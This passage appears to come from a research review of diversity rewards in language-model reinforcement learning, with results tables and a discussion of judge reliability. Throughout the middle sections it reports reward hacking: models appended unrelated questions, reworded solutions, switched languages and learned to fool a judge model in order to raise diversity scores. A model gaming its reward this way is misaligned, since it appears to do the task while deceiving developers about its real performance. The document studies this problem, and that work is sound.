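| Training | 3B model | 3B model, Claude as judge | 3B model, mean of three runs | 7B model |
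|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.129 | – | 1.956 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.786 | 1.791 | 1.707 | 1.761 |
| With embedding reward | 1.853 | 1.766 | 1.690 | 1.508 |
| With textual reward | 1.519 | 1.756 | 1.613 | 1.524 |
| With equation reward | 1.884 | 1.712 | 1.753 | 1.573 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches, and no diversity reward clearly prevented the loss. The small advantages of the embedding and equation rewards in the first column are within the variation between runs, and in the 7B model all three rewards did worse than ordinary training. The rewards could still be worth using for other reasons, such as accuracy. On olympiad problems, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 15.2% to 27.8% with ordinary training and to 29.3% with the equation reward.

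### How the score rises while the approaches disappear

The textual and equation rewards did keep their own scores up during training. To see how, Lee and colleagues split the textual score T into two parts:

T = α × d_same + (1 − α) × d_different

where α is the share of pairs with the same approach, and the two d's are the average distances within and between approaches. Suppose α rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the distance within approaches rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the distance between them stays at 0.7. T rises from 0.56 to 0.62, although there are fewer pairs with different approaches. In the real training run, 80.6% of the gain in T between steps 25 and 100 came from greater distances within approaches. The equation score showed a similar pattern.

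Hu and colleagues argued that their gains were more than surface variation, because another language model ranked their solutions best in 76.4% of cases. That model judged completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, so its ranking is evidence about quality and doesn't show whether the approaches varied.

Some models raised the score in cruder ways. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final answer and diversity, a model solved a word problem about coins and then added an unrelated question about powers of five. They tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between prompt and response, but the model then solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and added a new one about Bobby's dog. Hu and colleagues found that answers grew very long when wrong ones could also earn the diversity bonus. They therefore give the bonus only to correct solutions, cap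 it and shrink it as training proceeds.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewarded a model for four-word sequences that no other answer contained. The model learned to add comments after its answer on how hard the problem was, or to switch languages. Its average accuracy on four mathematics competitions was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% achieved with ordinary training.

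A diversity score can work on ordinary text but fail on text from a model trained to raise it. In ordinary solutions, a different method usually brings different wording, so a measure of wording carries some information about method. Training rewards any change that raises the score, and rewording a solution is easier than finding a new method, so the model can raise its score without using new methods. This applies to both embeddings and word counts. Trying twenty prompts and keeping the one with the highest diversity score carries a milder form of the same risk. A second measure that wasn't used to make the choice can reveal the problem, provided it doesn't share the first one's weakness.

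### Rewarding a judgment of meaning

A reward that responds to meaning should be harder to satisfy with rewording. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise equivalent answers, using the human labels from NoveltyBench, and multiplied each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that the classifier considered different. The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench for Llama-3.1-8B:

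| Training | Distinct answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 5.28 |
| Quality reward | 2.08 |
| Quality and four-word runs | 3.59 |
| Quality and classifier | 5.49 |

The classifier reward kept the variety that the quality reward removed, and average accuracy in the mathematics competitions also rose, to 26.9%. However, NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with another classifier trained on the same labels, so errors that both classifiers make could raise the score. In one example, a larger model picked 53 four times when asked for a number between 1 and 100. After training, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, each with an explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat repeated picks with different explanations as real variation, but a user who wanted another number would disagree.

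Lee and colleagues tried rewarding variety of approach directly. GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run during training, so they used Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, to sort each group of solutions by approach. When n solutions in a group shared an approach, each received a reward of 1/√n, a smoothed version of this, or 1/n. With 1/√n, the total reward is 2.8 for eight solutions that share one approach and 8 for eight solutions with different approaches.

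| Training of the 3B model | Approaches according to Qwen | Approaches according to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| With 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| With smoothed 1/√n | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| With 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches in the model's solutions after training with the Qwen reward than after ordinary training. Before training it counted more approaches than Qwen did, but afterwards it counted fewer. With 1/√n, Qwen's count fell by 18% from its starting value and GPT-5.2's by 38%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only Qwen counts as different.

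The disagreement between the judges is good evidence for this, but it doesn't show which features of the text caused Qwen's errors. GPT-5.2's agreement with people was tested on solutions from models without this training, so its count might be less reliable here too. The experiment covers a single small model, so a stronger judge or a different training method might do better.

### Checking the judges

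Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which of two models gave more varied responses and averaged its scores over both orders of presentation. This guards against the preference for the second set that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also compared a language model's preferences with people's on 18 prompts and described the two as highly correlated, but the published scores have a correlation of only 0.41, with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.74. The language model and the people both mostly favoured the model trained for diversity, but they agreed much less about which prompts showed the largest difference.

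GPT-4o-mini's explanations also suggest that it rewards superficial variety. It gave one model credit for varied formatting and another for stories whose characters had different names and professions. NoveltyBench would not count a change of names as a difference.

A small trained classifier can be better than a prompted language model at judging whether two answers are equivalent. Li, Zhang and colleagues' classifier matched the human labels on 78% of 100 test pairs, and GPT-4o and o1-mini, given only instructions, did worse. Their mathematics classifier reached 89%, but its labels came from another language model, so that figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

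Validation sets can mislead if researchers also use them to improve the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge tuned to match human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Lee and colleagues avoided this by developing their prompt on separate examples, so their 85% is a fairer estimate for problems like the 20 they used.

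A judge is less likely to make such errors on a narrower task. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) have a language model label each story on eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and average the entropy of the labels. By this score, larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before instruction training and less varied ones after it. The judge doesn't have to decide whether two stories are the same, but the score measures variety only in the listed attributes. Giving the main characters different names raises the entropy of one of the eight attributes, even if every story has the same plot.
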